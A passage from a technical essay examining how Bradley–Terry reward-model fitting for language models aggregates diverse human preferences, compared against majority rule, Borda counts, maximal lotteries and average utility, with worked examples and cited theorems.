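A majority prefers a to b when p(a,b) is above 1/2. A Condorcet winner is an option that a majority prefers to every other option, and a Condorcet loser is one that loses to every other option. Majorities can also form a cycle, in which one majority prefers a to b, another prefers b to c, and a third prefers c to a.

The running example has no cycle. Option a is the Condorcet winner, and 60% of people even rank it first, but the fit with equal weights puts b on top. With equal weights the fitted order follows the win totals, and a's total minus b's is

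[p(a,b) − p(b,a)] + Σ_x [p(a,x) − p(b,x)],

where x runs over the other options. The first bracket is a's direct margin over b, here 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. The only other option is c, which contributes 0.6 − 0.9 = −0.3. Because b does so much better than a against c, it makes up for losing to a directly.

Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia (2020), in *Axioms for Learning from Pairwise Comparisons*, give a nearly identical example with counts. Option a beats b 3–2 and c 3–2, while b beats c 10–1, and the Bradley–Terry fit places b 0.32 above a. They then vary the number of b's wins over c. The Bradley–Terry fit ties a and b when b beats c 4–1, and any further win over c puts b ahead, even though a still beats b 3–2.

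### How large a majority can lose

Suppose there are m options. A share q of people rank a first and b second, and everybody else ranks b first and a last. In Borda points, each person in the first group puts a ahead of b by 1, and each person in the second puts b ahead by m − 1. So b comes out ahead when

(1 − q)(m − 1) > q, which means q < (m − 1)/m.

With three options the limit is two thirds, so the 60% majority in the running example can lose. The limit is 90% with ten options and 99% with a hundred.

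A majority larger than the one in the example cannot lose, because anyone who prefers a to b ranks a at least one place higher, and anyone who prefers b ranks it at most m − 1 places higher. This limit also holds when people choose noisily, each following their own Bradley–Terry model, because the Gumbel construction from the first section represents each person as a random draw from a set of rankings.

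The fitted gap can be large. For example, if there are ten options, q = 80%, and people order the eight options other than a and b at random, the fitted model predicts that 70% of people would choose b over a, whereas 20% actually would.

If the two options in each comparison are drawn independently from a distribution D, the limit on the share of people whose preference between a and b the fitted order can contradict becomes 1 − (D(a) + D(b))/2. If two responses each make up 1% of a language model's output, the fitted order could therefore reverse them even though nearly 99% of people agree on which is better.

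### What a Condorcet winner is guaranteed

A Condorcet winner never comes last in the fitted order. It wins more than half of its comparisons against each other option, and the fit has to reproduce its win total. If it had the lowest score, the model would predict that it wins at most half of those comparisons, so its predicted total would be too low. By the same argument, a Condorcet loser never comes first. Both results hold for any weights, because the win-total condition does, but they require that every option's score can move freely.

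The guarantee is weak, though. Suppose 51% of rankings of ten options put option a first and option z last, while the other 49% put a last and z just above it. The other eight options fill the remaining places in random order. Then a gets 4.59 points, z gets 0.49, and each of the other eight gets 4.99, so a finishes ninth even though a majority ranks it first.

### When the majority order survives

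The formula for the difference in win totals also shows that if a majority prefers a to b, and a does at least as well as b against every third option, the fit ranks a above b. A population in which this condition holds for every pair satisfies strong stochastic transitivity. *Model-free Rank Aggregation in the Presence of Rater Heterogeneity* (Zhang and Chen, 2025) defines this to mean that whenever a ranks above b and b above c, p(a,c) is at least as large as both p(a,b) and p(b,c), and all three are at least 1/2. Weak stochastic transitivity requires only that all three be at least 1/2, so that the majority preferences form a single order.

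The running example is weakly but not strongly transitive, because p(a,c) is 0.6, which is less than p(b,c) at 0.9. Any population that follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly is strongly transitive, so the model's order never contradicts a majority in such a population.

Noothigattu and colleagues considered all datasets with three options in which majorities prefer a to b, a to c and b to c, and drew the three majority shares uniformly between 50% and 100%. The Bradley–Terry order differed from the majority order in 16.6% of the draws, and the Thurstone–Mosteller order differed in 17.8%.

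When all pairs are weighted equally, the Bradley–Terry fit contradicts a majority in exactly one sixth of cases. Let X, Y and Z be the amounts by which p(a,b), p(a,c) and p(b,c) exceed 1/2. The fit ranks b above a when 2X + Y < Z, and c above b when 2Z + Y < X. Each condition holds in one twelfth of the cube of possible values, and the two can't hold together. Strong transitivity, which guarantees that the fit follows the majorities, holds in a third of the cube. In the remaining half, the fit follows the majorities even though strong transitivity fails.

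#### Real preference data

The one-sixth rate assumes that datasets are spread evenly over the cube of possible datasets, and real preferences may not be. Measuring the real rate would require many people's answers on every pair within a set of options. Reward-model datasets seldom have these, since a typical response appears in only one comparison.

Real data provide some indirect evidence. Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, used a dataset called Machine Deliberation that keeps each annotator's labels. Their method for enforcing unanimous and majority preferences left 16% fewer violations than a linear Bradley–Terry model, so the ordinary fit does contradict annotators there. This is a relative reduction, so it doesn't show how often the contradictions occur. A linear model can also contradict a majority simply because its features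 can't express the right order. Zhang and Chen applied a majority-based method to tennis results and a survey of sushi preferences, and reported meaningful departures from the rankings of parametric models such as Bradley–Terry.

### Which voting axioms the fit satisfies

Social choice theorists judge a voting rule by axioms, which are properties they think a reasonable rule should have. Noothigattu and colleagues asked which axioms a maximum-likelihood fit satisfies when it pools many people's comparisons. Freedman and colleagues used such a fit to help prioritize patients in a kidney-exchange algorithm. They asked online workers which of two kidney patients should receive a transplant, fitted one Bradley–Terry model to all the answers, and used the resulting order of patient profiles in the algorithm.

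Two of the four axioms hold for a large class of models that includes Bradley–Terry:

- Pareto efficiency. If a beats b more often than not, and has more wins and fewer losses than b against every third option, then a does not score below b. Otherwise, swapping their two scores would make the data more probable.
- Monotonicity. An extra win for a over b never lowers a relative to any option and never raises b relative to any option.

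Pareto efficiency here applies to the comparison counts, not to people's underlying preferences. In the earlier example with option x, the fit ranked x above a even though everybody preferred a to x, because people had compared a and x with different opponents.

The fit can violate the other two axioms. One of them, pairwise majority consistency, requires the fit to follow the majority order whenever there is one, and the fit in the running example does not. Noothigattu and colleagues describe this failure as a trade-off in which respecting a strong preference on one pair means overriding a majority on another. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) shows that linear reward functions can violate this axiom too, even when people compare every pair equally often.

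Bradley–Terry fitting violates separability, which requires that if the fits to two datasets each rank a above c, the fit to the combined data does too. Suppose a beats c 6–4 in both datasets. In the first, c also beats b 100–1, and in the second, b also beats a 100–1. In each separate fit, a scores 0.41 higher than c. In the combined fit, c scores about 3.9 higher than a because c beats b and b beats a by such large margins.

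The Bradley–Terry fit fails this way only when a dataset compares some pairs more often than others. If each dataset compares all pairs equally often, the win totals add up when the datasets merge, so the fit is separable. Even then, the Thurstone–Mosteller fit is not separable and fails on about 1.5% of random pairs of such datasets with three options.

Switching to another rule that takes full rankings as input won't give a designer both separability and a guarantee of following the majority order. The separable rules of this kind are exactly the positional scoring rules, and none of them always follows the majority order.

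### What the fit does with a cycle

Maura-Rivero and colleagues give the standard example of a cycle with three people. Ana ranks red first, then blue, then green; Bob ranks green, red, blue; and Carla ranks blue, green, red. Two of the three prefer red to blue, two prefer blue to green, and two prefer green to red. Every colour has the same win total, so the fit gives all three the same score and predicts an even split on every pair, as it would if nobody had any preference.

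Maura-Rivero and colleagues point out that chance in training will then give one colour a slightly higher reward. A language model trained hard on that reward will favour that colour for no good reason.

An uneven cycle does produce an order. Suppose 70% prefer a to b, 60% prefer b to c, and 55% prefer c to a. The win totals are 1.15 for a, 0.95 for c and 0.90 for b. The fitted order a, c, b contradicts two of the three majorities, although the order a, b, c would contradict only the smallest. The fit lowers all three majorities by the same amount, about 12 percentage points, rather than reversing only the smallest. The fitted values are 58%, 48% and 43%, so the last two are no longer majorities.

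No set of scores could have agreed with all three majorities. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that some reward function agrees with every majority if and only if the majorities form no cycle. The theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find such a function. In the running example one exists, but the Bradley–Terry fit still contradicts at least one majority.

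More flexible models can represent cycles, but they are harder to fit. *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons* (Makhijani and Ugander, 2018) proves that no parametric model with a concave log-likelihood can represent a cycle. Without concavity, a fitting program that climbs to a peak is not guaranteed to have found the highest one. The paper's own model gives each option a position in several dimensions and combines several utility functions by vote. With three dimensions, it can match any choice probabilities among three options, including both cycles above.

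### Methods that keep the majorities

#### Majority labels

The simplest change, described earlier, is to replace the votes on each pair with the majority's choice before fitting. The fitted scores then rank options by the number of majority contests they win (the Copeland order). A Condorcet winner comes first because it wins all m − 1 of its contests and no other option can. If there are no cycles or ties, the options have m − 1, m − 2, ..., 0 wins, and the order agrees with the majority on every pair. According to Nasipuri and colleagues, Xiao and colleagues (2025) reach the same rule by weighting the Bradley–Terry loss with indicators of the majority's choice.

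The method discards the size of each majority, so a 51% majority counts as much as a 99% one. It also needs enough labels to find the majority. Suppose developers collect k labels for each comparison, each from a different random person, and keep only the majority's choice. In the running example, the expected win totals are:

| Labels per comparison | Total for a | Total for b |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
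| 3 | 1.30 | 1.32 |
| 5 | 1.37 | 1.31 |

With one label per comparison, that label is used as it is, and the fit is the usual Borda-like one. With three, the majority of the labels still disagrees with the population's majority in 35% of comparisons between *a* and *b*, and *b* stays ahead of *a*. It takes five labels per comparison to put *a* first.

#### Maximum-score ranking

Zhang and Chen drop the scores and look for the ranking that agrees with the most individual comparisons. In the running example, the order a, b, c agrees with 70% of equally weighted comparisons and b, a, c with 63%, so a comes first. In the uneven cycle, the method goes against the smallest majority and returns a, b, c.

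When the majorities form one consistent order, that order is best on every pair separately, so the comparison weights don't affect the answer in the limit, although they can reverse a Bradley–Terry fit. Zhang and Chen prove that their estimate approaches the correct order, but their general assumption is that every rater is more likely than not to agree with that order on each pair. The 40% who always choose b over a would violate this assumption. The running example satisfies it only if a new random person makes each comparison, so that p describes every rater equally well.

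Finding the best ranking exactly is NP-hard, meaning no known algorithm does it quickly in every case. Ten options already have 3.6 million possible orders. Zhang and Chen use an approximate search instead. The result is only an order, so a developer who wants to train a language model on reward differences would have to get the sizes of those differences from somewhere else.

Nasipuri and colleagues constrain the reward function to follow majority preferences. They drop enough of these preferences to break every cycle, but never drop a unanimous preference, and require the reward function to respect the rest by a fixed margin. A Condorcet winner is never part of a cycle, so none of its majority wins are dropped and it still comes first.

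#### Maximal lotteries

A third approach is to choose a probability distribution over options instead of a single best option. A maximal lottery is a distribution that no other distribution beats, meaning that if one option is drawn from it and a rival is drawn from any other distribution, people prefer the rival at most half the time. It is the equilibrium strategy of a game in which two players each name an option and the majority margin between those options determines the payoff.

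Nash learning from human feedback trains a language model to play this game against a copy of itself, using pairwise preferences instead of a score for each response. Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that this method approximates a maximal lottery, and they found in controlled experiments that it supported majority preferences better than standard training on a reward model did.

If there is a Condorcet winner, the lottery always picks it, so a gets probability 1 in the running example. In the three-colour cycle, each colour gets one third. In the uneven cycle, each option's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two, which gives 29% for a, 14% for b and 57% for c. The Bradley–Terry fit ranks a first in this cycle, so the two methods can disagree even about the top option.

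Following majorities has its own drawbacks. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* that maximal lotteries violate monotonicity, so an option can lose probability by moving up in somebody's ranking. They also consider two options, one with just over 50% support and the other with just under. Without a penalty for departing from the original language model, both reward-model training and Nash learning always produce the more popular option, so a tiny shift in opinion flips the result completely.

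One alternative is to produce each option as often as people rank it first, which here means 60% a, 30% b and 10% c. But pairwise data don't determine those shares. The running example's choice probabilities could also come from a population in which 50% rank a first, 40% b and 10% c. Kim and colleagues therefore work out which shares are compatible with the data and choose probabilities roughly proportional to them.

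### The incentive to misreport

Monotonicity does not guarantee honesty. Someone who is asked about a and b can only help a by choosing a, but an honest answer about another pair can hurt a. In the running example, a person who wants a to win and is asked "b or c?" helps b against every option, including a, by answering honestly.

As shown earlier, a comes first if a fifth of the 60% group falsely choose c over b. The lie carries little risk for them, because a would still win if the whole group did it, with totals of 1.2 for a, 1.1 for c and 0.7 for b. The 10% who rank c first could respond by choosing b over c, which would raise b's total from 1.3 to 1.4. A third of the 60% group would then have to lie, instead of a fifth, for a to come first.

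Under a rule that always picks the Condorcet winner, the 60% would have no reason to lie and the other 40% could not change the result, since a wins its contests whatever they report. But by the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, any deterministic rule under which at least three options can win gives somebody a reason to misreport in some situation, unless one person dictates the result. Kim and colleagues show that under both the Borda rule and maximal lotteries, a group smaller than the whole population can sometimes guarantee that its favourite is chosen by misreporting its preferences.

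How much this matters in practice is less clear. A paid annotator sees two responses at a time and usually doesn't know which others are in the pool, so they would struggle to work out which lie helps. An organised group of users who vote repeatedly on a public leaderboard would find this easier.

### Is overruling a majority a fault?

In the running example, everyone ranks b first or second, whereas 40% of people rank a last. A company that has to give everybody the same answer might reasonably prefer b for that reason.

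A related argument is that majority contests don't measure how much people care. Someone who ranks a first and b second may hardly mind which wins, while someone who ranks b first and a last probably cares. The number of options people place between a and b is some evidence of how strongly they prefer one to the other, and a Borda count uses it.

The old complaint that language models are bland counts against this. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests that they may sound like "the safe average" partly because of the statistical form of the loss, not only because developers trained them to be cautious. That is plausible, but the blandness could also come from the annotation guidelines or the choice of annotators. Separating these causes would require training models on the same labels with different aggregation rules.

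Maura-Rivero and colleagues object that an irrelevant option can change the winner. In their example, three of five people prefer blue to red, so blue wins with only these two colours. If green is added, and all five rank it below red, red wins the Borda count by 7 points to 6. A defender of Borda would reply that green is relevant, because the two people who prefer red also rank blue below green, while the three who prefer blue rank red second.

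That reply depends on green being a meaningful point of comparison, but in language-model data the other options are whatever the developers happened to sample. In the ten-option case, 89% of people rank a just above b, and 11% rank b first and a last. The fit puts b first because the minority place eight options between b and a. If those eight are paraphrases of one mediocre answer, the Borda count has counted a single dislike eight times. Merging the paraphrases leaves three options and lowers the majority that a needs to come first from 90% to two thirds, so a comes first.

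## When does the fitted order match average utility?

Average utility takes full account of how much people care, which majority contests ignore and a Borda count measures only roughly. The average utility of an option a is ū(a) = Σ_k q_k · u_k(a), the benefit that a randomly drawn user can expect from a. A developer who has to give everybody the same answer therefore has a reason to maximise it. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if people reported their utilities as numbers rather than comparing options, a least-squares fit with one score per option would converge to ū, because the mean minimises the average squared error.

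Averaging utilities only makes sense if we can compare one person's utilities with another's. Adding 5 to all of one person's utilities raises every option's average by the same amount, so the order doesn't change, but doubling them doubles that person's influence. We therefore have to decide when a gap of 1 matters as much to one person as to another. Because choices are noisy, we could base the unit on how consistently each person chooses. But a careful annotator with a mild preference may be as consistent as a careless one with a strong preference. Treating equal consistency as equal benefit is an assumption about welfare that we can't test with choice data.

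The average also ignores how benefits are spread. Halpern and colleagues compare a response worth 2 to everybody with one worth 3 to half the population and 1 to the other half. Both average 2, but a more egalitarian measure, such as the product of people's utilities, is higher for the first.

### Equal disagreement about every option

A person's utility for option a can be written as ū(a) + ε(a), where ū(a) is the population average and ε(a) is that person's deviation from it. Theorem 3.2 of Siththaranjan et al. assumes that the deviations for different options are independent and identically distributed, and that the difference between two deviations has a positive probability of falling in any interval just above zero. Normal and uniform deviations meet the second condition. Under these assumptions, the fitted order matches the order of average utility if people always choose the option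 with the higher utility and every pair has equal weight.

To see why, suppose ū(a) > ū(b) and take any third option c. Option a beats c when ū(a) + ε(a) > ū(c) + ε(c). Replacing ū(a) with the smaller ū(b) cannot raise the chance of this, and replacing ε(a) with ε(b) leaves it unchanged because the two have the same distribution. So a beats c at least as often as b does. In the direct contest, ε(b) − ε(a) is symmetric about zero, so a wins more than half the time. Option a therefore has the larger win total, and by the Borda theorem the model ranks it above b. Since a majority also prefers a to b, majorities, Borda scores and average utility all give the same order in such a population.

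The result doesn't require a person's deviations to be independent across options. If someone values every option 2 points higher than others do, their deviations are correlated, but the extra points cancel in every comparison. Requiring the deviations to have the same distribution for every option is more restrictive, because it means people can't disagree more about one option than another. This is implausible for language-model responses, where one answer may take a political side and another may refuse to.

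### Small gaps

The other favourable case allows any pattern of disagreement but requires noisy choosers whose utility gaps are all small. Near zero the logistic function is almost a straight line:

σ(t) ≈ 1/2 + t/4.

Averaging a straight line over people gives the line's value at the average gap, so

p(a,b) ≈ 1/2 + (ū(a) − ū(b))/4.

A Bradley–Terry model whose scores are the average utilities predicts σ(ū(a) − ū(b)), which has the same approximation, so these scores nearly match every pair. The fitted scores therefore end up close to average utility however the comparisons are weighted, provided that comparisons link all the options.

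At a gap of t, the straight line is off by at most |t|³/48. It gives 75% instead of 73% at a gap of 1, but 100% instead of 88% at a gap of 2. If nobody's gap between any two options exceeds δ, and the options in each comparison are drawn independently from one distribution, then the difference between two Borda scores is a quarter of the difference in average utility, plus an error of at most δ³/24. So the fitted order can misrank two options only if their average utilities are within δ³/6 of each other. This bound is about 0.02 for δ = 0.5 and about 1.3 for δ = 2.

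Shirali and colleagues give an example in which more noise corrects the fitted order. In their two-type population from the section on the choice of pairs, response 1 has an average utility of 4.5 and response 2 an average of 5. When the three responses are equally likely to be drawn, the fit puts response 1 first. Halving all the utility gaps, which makes everyone's choices noisier, puts response 2 first, as average utility does. One type prefers response 2 to response 1 by 6 points, and the other prefers response 1 by 5. With the original gaps, both types nearly always choose the response they prefer, so the extra point hardly affects the data.

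The practical drawback is that the scores best reflect average utility when each label carries very little information. At a gap of 0.2, people choose the better option only 55% of the time, and it takes about 400 comparisons to tell that reliably from an even split.

### The running example with utilities attached

So far, the running example has had rankings but no utilities in its main version. Siththaranjan and colleagues assign these:

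| Share of population | Utility of a | Utility of b | Utility of c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| 30% | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 10% | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Average | 6 | 2.8 | 2 |

The majorities and average utility both rank a first, b second and c third, but the equal-weight fit still puts b first. The people with the most at stake are the majority here, so the fit can go wrong even when no majority is outvoting a minority with more at stake.

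The failure depends on people always choosing the option they prefer. If the same people chose noisily with these utilities, b would beat c only 68% of the time, because nobody's utilities for the two differ by more than 1. Option a would then come first, with a win total of 1.29 to b's 1.04. Multiplying all the utilities by 2.5 would make the choices consistent enough that b would come first again.

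The rankings alone don't make choosing b a mistake either. If the 60% group valued a at 3.1 instead of 10, every choice would stay the same, but a's average utility would drop to 1.86 and b's would be the highest.

### Contested options

Suppose utilities vary across people as independent normal variables, and everyone chooses the option with the higher utility. An option that people disagree about can then rank below another in the fitted order, even when its average utility is higher and a majority prefers it.

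| Option | Mean utility | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 3 |
| b | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| c | 0 | 0 |

A normal variable with mean m and standard deviation s is positive with probability Φ(m/s), where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. So a beats c with probability Φ(1/3), or 63%, and b beats c with probability Φ(4), which is almost 100%. The difference a − b has mean 0.2 and standard deviation √(3² + 0.2²) ≈ 3.01, so a beats b 53% of the time. The win totals are 1.16 for a and 1.47 for b. With equal weights, the fitted scores are 1.26 for a and 1.75 for b, with c at 0.

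Against c, an option's win rate depends on its mean divided by its standard deviation, so b gains from being slightly but reliably better than c. Option a would need a mean of about 1.84, more than twice b's, to come first. Noise in people's choices narrows b's lead here too. If each person followed their own Bradley–Terry model, b would beat c only 69% of the time and lead a by 1.17 to 1.14.

Shirali and colleagues describe a similar effect as promoting mediocrity. In their example about summaries, one type of person values a long summary at 4, a medium one at 1 and a short one at 0. A second type swaps the values for long and short, and a third values the medium summary at 1 and the others at 0. If the types are equally common, long and short both average 1.33 and medium averages 1, but medium gets the highest fitted score when people choose noisily. Its lead is only about 0.01, so a language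 model trained on these scores would barely favour medium summaries. If people always chose the summary they valued more, medium would beat each of the others two thirds of the time and the lead would be large.

In the Pew survey on electric vehicles, the fourth answer, "not at all likely", had the highest estimated average utility, but the third had the highest Borda score against equally likely competitors. Each political group ranked the third answer only second or third.

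#### The Pell Grant

In another example by Siththaranjan and colleagues, a company trains a chatbot to help high-school students with college admissions. It asks customers whether they want information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Most customers have high incomes and would rather see something else, so the chatbot learns to mention the grant less. Most users benefit slightly, but low-income students may never hear about money that could pay for college.

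Suppose that 80% of customers have high incomes and lose 1 point when the chatbot mentions the grant, while the other 20% gain 20 points. Mentioning it is worth 3.2 points on average. But if each customer always chooses what suits them, 80% choose the response without the mention, and the response with it scores ln 4, or about 1.39, lower. The fitted gap would be the same if the grant were worth 2,000 points to those who need it. Majority-based methods would give the same order, since there are only two options and most customers prefer the response without the mention.

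In practice, the chatbot could ask about family income and adjust its answer accordingly. The conflict is greatest when it can't tell who is asking, which is one of the situations where Shirali and colleagues say a single policy is essential.

### Why no method can always succeed

The fit's failures might suggest looking for a better loss function. Theorem 3.4 of Siththaranjan and colleagues rules out a complete cure. Suppose that everybody values a at 0, and consider two possible populations:

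| | Half the people value b at | The other half value b at | Average utility of b |
|---|---|---|---|
| First population | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| Second population | 1 | −3 | −1 |

People always choose the option with the higher utility, so in both populations half choose b and half choose a. The data are identical, however many comparisons anyone collects, so a deterministic method must return the same scores for both populations. Ranking b above a is wrong for the second population, and ranking a above b or tying them is wrong for the first.

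With noisy choosers, these two populations would be easy to tell apart, since b would get 61% of choices in the first and 39% in the second. But other pairs of populations can't be told apart by their choices, such as the two in the section on shrinking gaps, where a got 52.6% of choices in both although the average gaps had opposite signs. Halpern and colleagues explain that the same problem arises for any curve from gaps to probabilities that isn't a straight line, because the average probability across people then doesn't determine the average gap.

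The theorem covers only anonymous comparisons. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per annotator can be enough to identify the distribution of types if utilities depend linearly on known features of the responses and some mild further conditions hold. The time people take to answer may also indicate how strongly they feel.

### Why the average and not some other summary?

Even a developer who knew every annotator's type and had unlimited choices from each could learn only the gaps between a type's utilities, because adding a constant to all of them leaves the type's Bradley–Terry choices unchanged. A rule for combining the types should therefore give the same order whichever constant we add to each type's utilities. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under weak regularity conditions, only affine combinations can do this, meaning weighted sums of the types' utilities plus a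 constant.

Otherwise, the fitted order can differ from the order by average utility. For example, type A might value two responses at 3 and 0, while type B values them at 1 and 2.

| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest utility | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Product of utilities | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Average utility | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Lowest utility, after adding 5 to type A | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Product, after adding 5 to type A | 8 | 10 | 2 |
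| Average, after adding 5 to type A | 4.5 | 3.5 | 1 |

Type A's choices cannot show whether its utilities are 3 and 0 or 8 and 5, but the first two rules give different answers in the two cases. Only the average gives the same answer in both. Among affine combinations, Shirali and colleagues prefer the one that weights each person equally, because any other would need a strong justification.

The result applies only to rules that score a response using people's utilities for that response alone. The Borda count also gives a consistent order, but the theorem doesn't cover that rule, which also uses utilities for the competing responses. A developer who wants to protect the worst-off type can measure utilities from a meaningful zero, such as the value of getting no answer. This fixes the constants, so the lowest utility and the product are well defined, but it requires information beyond the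 choices.

### How much average utility can the fit lose?

A method that cannot always find the best option can still be judged by how far below the best its choice may fall. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures this with a ratio called distortion. For a given population and unlimited data, distortion is the highest average utility of any option divided by the average utility that the method achieves. A method's overall distortion is the largest value that any population can produce. In this model, all utilities lie between 0 and 1, and a person chooses a over b with probability σ(η·(u(a) − u(b))). The sharpness of choice, η, is the log-odds that someone picks an option they value at 1 over one they value at 0.

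The bounds depend on one quantity:

K = (η/2) · (1 + e^(−η))/(1 − e^(−η)).

Maximal lotteries choose an option at random, with probabilities that no other distribution beats, and their distortion is exactly K. The Borda winner is the top option in the fit when the two options in each comparison are drawn independently. Its distortion is more than K and at most K². As η grows, K approaches η/2, so the upper bound for Borda grows like η²/4. The best lower bound grows like η, so the true rate is not known.

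| Sharpness η | Chance of choosing an option worth 0 over one worth 1 | Maximal lotteries (K) | Upper bound for Borda (K²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 12% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 4.6 | 1% | 2.34 | 5.50 |
| 10 | 0.005% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The first rows agree with the small-gap result, since little can go wrong when choices are noisy. As each person's choices approach perfect consistency, both guarantees disappear. Gölz and colleagues assume, without measuring it, a 1% chance of choosing the worst option over the best, and call the resulting 2.34 quite reasonable for a worst case.

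K compares two slopes of the choice curve. Near a tie, each unit of utility changes the choice probability by η/4. Over the full range from a tie to a gap of 1, the average change per unit is only σ(η) − 1/2. K is the first slope divided by the second, so it says how much more a unit of weak preference can count than a unit of strong preference. Using the two slopes as bounds, and writing U for average utility, the probability that x beats y is at most

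1/2 + (η/4)·U(x) − (σ(η) − 1/2)·U(y).

A maximal lottery beats the best option at least half the time. Setting x to the lottery and y to the best option therefore gives (η/4)·U(lottery) ≥ (σ(η) − 1/2)·U(best), so the best option's average utility is at most K times the lottery's. The proof for Borda has to compare both the winner and the best option with the pool, so the factor K applies twice.

Gölz and colleagues also prove that no method that uses one comparison per person can guarantee less than K when there are many options. In their example, a small minority values one special option at 1 and the rest at 0. Everybody else values the special option at 0 and the rest at a tiny positive amount, set so that every pair splits evenly. The data then look the same whichever option is special. With η = 4.6 and a minority of 1%, the special option has an average utility of 0.010 and each of the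 others has 0.0043.

The ratio between the two average utilities is 2.34, but the loss is less than 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding 0.5 to everyone's utilities would lower the ratio to 1.01 without changing any choice or the absolute loss. A large distortion may therefore mean that all the options are nearly worthless to most people, and whether it is alarming depends on what a utility of zero represents.

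#### When the language model must stay close to the original

The usual penalty for moving away from the original language model can make the worst case worse. Gölz and colleagues construct a population in which nearly all comparisons involve a response c that the original model almost never produces. The fit ranks a and b mainly by how they do against c, and the trained model then chooses between a and b. In such cases, the distortion of reward-model training can grow exponentially with η. When the pairs aren't independent draws, it can exceed any bound that depends on η alone. Nash learning, which applies maximal lotteries to language models, keeps the guarantee of K.

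*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues) traces the exponential growth in distortion to a mismatch between the responses in the comparisons and those the model produces before training. If both come from the same distribution and developers clip extreme rewards, distortion grows only in proportion to η, which is the best possible rate up to a constant. A developer who samples the comparisons from the model about to be trained therefore avoids the worst of these results.

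#### Worst cases and typical data

The bounds come from worst-case populations, so they don't estimate how much average utility a typical reward model loses. Estimating that loss would require cardinal utilities for real users, which comparisons don't provide.

They also don't show which method does better on a particular population. In the running example, the maximal lottery always picks a. With the utilities in the table above, its average utility is 6, against 2.8 for the Borda winner b. If the 60% group instead values a at 3.1, the lottery still picks a, but its average falls to 1.86, while Borda's stays at 2.8.

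## What changes when a reward model scores options by their features?

So far, each option has had its own score, which the fit could change without affecting the others. A reward model has to score responses that nobody has compared, so it computes all its scores from the same parameters. Changing those parameters to raise one response's score usually changes other scores too.

The simplest version describes each option by a list of numbers, its features, and fits one slope θ_j for each feature:

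s(a) = Σ_j θ_j · x_j(a),

where x_j(a) is option a's value on feature j. According to *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Springall proposed this version in 1973, and it amounts to logistic regression on the difference between two options' features. Halpern and colleagues describe one way to build a reward model on this plan. The developers remove the final layer of a pretrained language model, use the numbers that the remaining layers compute for a response as its features, and fit only the slopes. Many developers train the layers underneath as well.

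### The new first-order condition

By the theorem of Pukdee and colleagues, the fit still approaches the smallest weighted KL divergence, but only among the scores that the parameters can produce. To find the minimum, we now differentiate with respect to each parameter instead of each score. The derivative of a pair's term with respect to its gap is the prediction minus the truth, as before, and the chain rule multiplies it by how fast the parameter changes that gap:

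Σ w(a,b) · [σ(s(a) − s(b)) − p(a,b)] · ∂(s(a) − s(b))/∂θ_j = 0, for every parameter j,

with one term for each pair. In the linear model, the last factor is x_j(a) − x_j(b). If the parameters are the scores themselves, the factor is 1, −1 or 0, and the condition reduces to the old one, in which predicted wins equal actual wins.

Grouping the terms of the linear condition by option gives

Σ_a x_j(a) · [predicted win total of a − actual win total of a] = 0.

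The predicted win totals therefore no longer have to match the observed totals for each option. The errors only have to sum to zero after we multiply each by its option's feature value. The proof of the Borda theorem needed a match for every option, so the theorem no longer applies.

It applies again if the features are rich enough to produce any set of score differences, which takes at least m − 1 features for m options. For example, two features are enough for three options unless the options lie on a straight line in feature space. A real reward model uses one set of parameters to score responses to many prompts, and the sum runs over all the prompts, so an error on one prompt can cancel an error on another.

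In the linear model the loss is convex, so any slopes that meet the condition give the best fit. A neural network's loss is generally not convex in its parameters, so the condition, which holds wherever the loss is flat, can be met without giving the best fit.

### A unanimous preference that the fit reverses

Suppose the only feature is how many pages a response runs beyond the first, and three responses have the values 0, 0.1 and 5. Everyone likes a few extra lines but not five extra pages, so they all rank 0.1 first, 0 second and 5 last. People compare each pair equally often and always choose the response they prefer.

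The fitted slope is −1.06, which gives scores of 0 for the response at 0, −0.11 for the one at 0.1 and −5.29 for the one at 5. The model therefore ranks the response at 0 above the one at 0.1, although everyone prefers the one at 0.1.

| Pair | True share | Prediction | Error × feature difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 over 0 | 100% | 47.4% | −0.0526 |
| 0 over 5 | 100% | 99.5% | +0.0252 |
| 0.1 over 5 | 100% | 99.4% | +0.0274 |

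The last column adds up to zero, as the condition requires. The error of 53 percentage points on the first pair balances two errors of about half a point because the feature differences in the other two pairs are about 50 times as large. The predicted win totals are 1.47 for the response at 0.1 and 1.52 for the one at 0, but the actual totals are 2 and 1.

This failure can occur even when everyone agrees. People's liking for a response rises and then falls with length, which a linear reward can't represent. Nasipuri and colleagues point out that such a reward can produce only two of the six possible orders of three options on a line. Here, a negative slope gets one unanimous preference wrong, and a positive slope gets two wrong. Collecting more comparisons of 0.1 extra pages with 0 would help only that pair. The slope stays negative until people compare those two responses 99 times as often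 as each of the other pairs. Beyond that point it turns positive, and the response with five extra pages ranks first.

The two misranked responses are almost the same length, but the error can also be large when their lengths differ more. If the middle response ran one page over instead of a tenth of a page, the model would predict that 36% of people prefer it to the shortest one, when everyone does.

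Adding the square of the length as a second feature would fix the problem. With two slopes, the model can produce any score differences among these three responses, so the fit can rank them correctly.

### When every annotator's own taste is linear

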